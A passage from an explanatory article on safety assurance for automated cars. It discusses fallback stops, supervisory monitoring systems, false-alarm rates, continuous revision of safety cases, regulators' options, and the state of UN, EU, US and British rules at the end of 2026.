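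Regulators may not learn about every bad stop either. In April 2026, SAE pointed out in a working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs that the draft UN text didn't require manufacturers to report when a car stopped in an unsafe place or conflicted with other traffic while stopping. A car that stopped just beyond a bend could therefore count as having completed its fallback successfully.

In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amending the UN rules to specify how a car hands control to a person, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. When a handover began, the car would suspend any films or games it had allowed. It would give up control gradually as the user took over, and could take it back if the vehicle became unsafe. The user would have to be in a position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately. Without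 the requirement to respond, a car might hand over to someone who is looking at the road but hasn't understood that she is now driving.

### A second system that watches the first

The car can begin a fallback only after something has detected a problem. Burton and McDermid describe a design in which a *managed system* drives the car while a *managing system* supervises. The managing system observes the managed system and the surroundings, estimates the current risk, and adapts the car's behaviour to keep that risk tolerable. For example, if the camera and radar have given conflicting readings five times in the last minute, the managing system might limit the car to 30 km/h until their readings match again.

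This design mainly addresses technical uncertainty, such as a detector that performs unpredictably in spray. It adds a second system that needs its own assurance. Engineers also have to show that the car stays safe after each adaptation, ideally without revalidating everything. A managing system that can switch ten functions on or off independently could put the car into 1,024 configurations.

Burton and McDermid raise a more basic objection, which makes the whole idea look circular:

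1. The managing system needs to know the conditions in which it should intervene.
2. If designers can state those conditions, they can build the managed system to cope with them.
3. If they can't state them, the managing system doesn't know when to intervene.

Either way, the second system seems to give no extra protection against conditions that nobody foresaw. Burton and McDermid reply that the managing system can use a fundamentally different model, which lets it make observations and deductions that the managed system cannot. They think machine learning is a promising way to build such models, but concede that for complex systems with high uncertainty, it will be difficult to "escape the trap of the semantic gap".

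The second step of the objection is too quick, because detecting trouble is often easier than doing the whole job properly. A smoke alarm works for fires whose causes its designer never considered, and it doesn't need to be able to put them out. A rule that slows the car when its sensor readings conflict doesn't need to identify the object that caused the conflict. Engineers could put this rule in the managed system, but a short rule on a separate computer is easier to check and keeps working if the main software fails.

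Two accidents give some support for using a different model. The Volvo's own emergency brake would probably have helped in Tempe if Uber had left it on, and a wheel-slip rule cut short the dragging in San Francisco. Neither was built as a managing system for the main software, but both used information differently from the software that had failed.

### False alarms and misses

A managing system also has to avoid raising the alarm constantly. Research presented by the European Commission in October 2026, and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, shows how hard this can be with two simple warning signs, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision. The researchers tested both on SHRP2, a collection of recordings of people driving in the United States that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes.

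Distance separated crashes from normal driving better than time to collision did, with an *area under the curve* of 0.883 versus 0.832. The 0.883 means that distance would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That result is less good than it sounds because crashes are rare. The following table assumes that one stretch of driving in 10,000 leads to a crash, and that the measure follows bell curves of equal width for crashes and for normal driving. Neither assumption comes from the research.

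| Normal stretches that set off an alarm | Crashes caught | False alarms for each crash caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 2,500 |
| 5% | 52% | about 970 |
| 1% | 26% | about 385 |

A car that braked at every alarm in the first row would be unbearable to ride in and would endanger traffic behind it. With the threshold in the last row, it would miss about three crashes in four and still have hundreds of false alarms for every crash it caught. The Commission proposes such measures for monitoring automated cars in service, where they are more useful because a false alarm only takes up some of an analyst's time. Distance also gives no warning of some hazards, such as when a car drives alone under a red X with plenty of space in front of it.

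Another approach is to detect any unfamiliar input. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues at DeepMind tested models that estimate how probable an image is, based on the images they were trained on. A model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than its training photographs, when it should have rated them as improbable. A monitor based on that rating would have accepted the unfamiliar pictures and might have rejected some familiar ones.

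Researchers have since found methods that separate those two collections much better. But they can test these methods only on unfamiliar images that somebody has collected, so the tests have the same circularity. Good results on house numbers, snow and escaped horses are evidence that the monitor will recognise something nobody thought to include, but they can't establish how often it will.

Unfamiliar inputs also aren't necessarily dangerous. A network may rate a bus with a new advertisement on its side as more unusual than a child about to run into the road. When a car follows a bad rule about solid lines, its camera images may all be ordinary. Burton and McDermid's reply is therefore convincing for errors of perception and for hazards that show up in some measurement the main software ignores, but much weaker when the specification misstates what people want. Burton and McDermid add that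 a complex system may change state so quickly that simple monitoring responds too late.

### Revising the safety case

People can correct a wrong intention or assumption, though more slowly than a managing system can slow down a car. In *continuous assurance*, a company keeps checking whether the argument in its safety case still holds. If it does not, the company changes the argument, the system or its operating rules. Burton and McDermid recommend that the company monitor the system's surroundings, how people use the system, the technical system itself, and the safety case.

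Suppose a robotaxi company claims in its safety case that its cars can stop for anyone on a crossing. The company bases this claim on the assumption that at most one person in 1,000 crosses faster than 3.5 m/s. Where parked cars hide the pavement, the robotaxi first detects people when they are 7 metres from its lane, and someone moving at 3.5 m/s reaches the lane two seconds later. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in two seconds from about 38 km/h, so the company limits its cars to that speed near such crossings.

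A scooter-hire firm then opens in the city. In one month, the robotaxis record 20,000 people on crossings, and 40 of them exceed 3.5 m/s, while the assumption allows for about 20. If the assumption still held and the crossings were independent, the probability of seeing 40 or more would be below one in 10,000. The company also checks that the fast crossings didn't all happen during one festival, because Burton and McDermid warn against mistaking a temporary effect for a real change.

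In the records, scooter riders travel at about 6 m/s. They cover the 7 metres in less than 1.2 seconds, and a robotaxi can stop in that time only if it is travelling at about 17 km/h or less. Nobody has been hurt, but the safety case is wrong. The company immediately lowers the speed limit at these crossings to 17 km/h. It also revises the argument, replacing the old assumption with one that includes scooters and noting that the earlier tests cover only people on foot.

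Engineers then write an update that recognises riders' heads above the parked cars when the riders are 12 metres from the lane. At 6 m/s, a rider takes two seconds to cover that distance, so 38 km/h would be safe again. The engineers test the update with scooters, repeat the earlier tests to check that the change hasn't made anything else worse, and submit the new evidence to the approval authority. The company lifts the restriction only after the authority accepts the evidence.

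This process can fail if the cars do not record the right thing. Burton and McDermid point out that some observations reach the company only through the technical system. If the software had labelled the riders as cyclists, the recorded number of fast pedestrians would not have changed. The company also needs enough observations to notice the problem, and the fleet is exposed to the danger while it collects them.

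In 2023, Burton and McDermid knew of no public data showing that carmakers monitored their safety analyses in this way. They cite an example from health care, where researchers used a probabilistic model to identify causes of harm that differed from those in the original hazard analysis. This example suggests the method is feasible but doesn't show how well it would work for a fleet of cars.

Whether updates should need renewed approval may become contentious. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that regulators oversee artificial intelligence through a company's processes for managing data, models and changes, so that model updates would not need reapproval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The robotaxi company could then install its scooter update sooner, but nobody outside the company would necessarily check whether the update had made the cars worse at recognising wheelchairs.

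### Three choices for a regulator

A regulator has to decide whether these measures together are enough, often before a suitable standard exists. Burton and McDermid describe three choices.

The regulator can *apply existing standards*, if necessary by restricting the system until the standards cover it. This works well for a lane-keeping system on a mapped motorway, because independent assessors know what to check. However, standards lag behind the technology, so passengers may wait years for a useful service. A system can also meet a standard that has the same omission as its specification.

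A regulator can *accept equivalent evidence*. It sets the outcomes it wants, and the manufacturer has to argue that its system is as safe as existing standards would require. This gives engineers more freedom to use new methods, but the regulator needs experts who can find the weak points in a long safety case. Burton and McDermid expect some assurance uncertainty to remain, and would compensate for it by setting conditions on deployment and monitoring the system in use.

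Or it can *prohibit deployment* when neither route provides an adequate argument. They admit that this might seem "draconian". A ban prevents harm from the system's unknown gaps but gives up any safety benefit over human drivers. It is easiest to defend when a system's failures could be severe and its developer cannot say how it would detect them, and harder to defend when the system has a good record on similar roads.

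The second choice seems best for automated driving, provided that the regulator can withdraw its approval. Burton and McDermid discuss a proposal by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body, for a separate regulator to monitor performance after approval. If one manufacturer's cars had too many accidents, that regulator would look for weaknesses in the manufacturer's system and safety argument. If all manufacturers' cars had the same problem, it would suspect the technical rules. Comparing manufacturers this way helps locate a gap, although several manufacturers could also share a faulty component from one supplier.

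### What the rules require at the end of 2026

The new UN rules largely follow the second approach. They require a safety case and an audited safety management system, and Sidley notes that the draft sets general requirements rather than numerical performance thresholds. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system should try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. Uber's decision not to brake hard when braking could only reduce the impact would be hard to justify under the latter requirement. electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that a system must be at least as safe as an attentive and competent human driver, a standard that someone still has to translate into tests.

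The UN forum voted for the rules in June 2026, but they are not yet binding. They exist in two versions under separate international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which countries recognise each other's approvals. A notice dated 30 July 2026 gives those countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object, which would take 13 of the 62 countries reported in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China, and each country decides how to put it into national law.

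| Rule | Status at the end of 2026 | Reporting after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not in force; objection period ends in January 2027 | Manufacturers report safety-relevant occurrences |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted; needs national action | Same approach, once a country adopts it |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Required for type approval |
| US crash-reporting order | In force since 2021 | Companies report certain crashes |
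| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Full implementation planned for late 2027 | Will provide for sharing safety data |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Published in 2025; voluntary guidance | No legal duty |

The EU already regulates the approval of fully automated vehicles through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026. ISO/TS 5083 gives engineers guidance on designing and checking Level 3 and Level 4 systems. ISO was still developing that document in 2023, when Burton and McDermid wrote that they knew of no published or planned standard that dealt adequately with resilience and emergent complexity.

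The American and UN reporting rules can reveal different problems. The American order covers crashes, so it doesn't require a report when a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. The UN rules go further and require manufacturers to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Under proposed guidance, these would include performance limitations that present an unreasonable risk within the car's operating domain, according to another entry in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The scooter problem might therefore qualify before anyone was hurt, but the company would first have to judge the risk unreasonable.

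### Interactions beyond the vehicle

The UN rules cover the manufacturer's safety management as well as the car, but they are less developed where the car depends on people and equipment outside it. In an October 2026 working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain divided remote support into observing a fleet, advising a car, driving it from a distance and disabling its automated features. The paper suggested that new requirements might cover how a car should behave when expected support doesn't arrive, a problem Waymo's cars faced during the San Francisco power cut. A requirement for each car would help, but regulators would also need to consider what happens when hundreds of cars lose support together.

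How automated cars should communicate with other road users is also unsettled. Japan proposed a lamp to show when a car is driving itself, and reported that about 70% of people surveyed in four countries wanted to be able to tell. The lamp could help police and other drivers, but some people might cut in more often if they expected an automated car to give way. The survey measured what people want, so it doesn't show how they would behave.

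The UN text also has gaps. A British paper from September 2026 found requirements that the text has no provision for assessing, and assessments that don't correspond to any requirement. Japan asked how the rules should treat end-to-end systems, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a decision or find the cause of an accident. If they can't find the cause, a company can still restrict its cars after a crash, but it may not know which assumption in the safety case to correct.

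Regulators plan to keep revising the rules. The UN group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may cover remote assistance, emergency responders and behaviour after a crash. Until these subjects have firmer rules, safety depends largely on whether manufacturers include the remote staff, the telephone network and the fire service in their safety cases.
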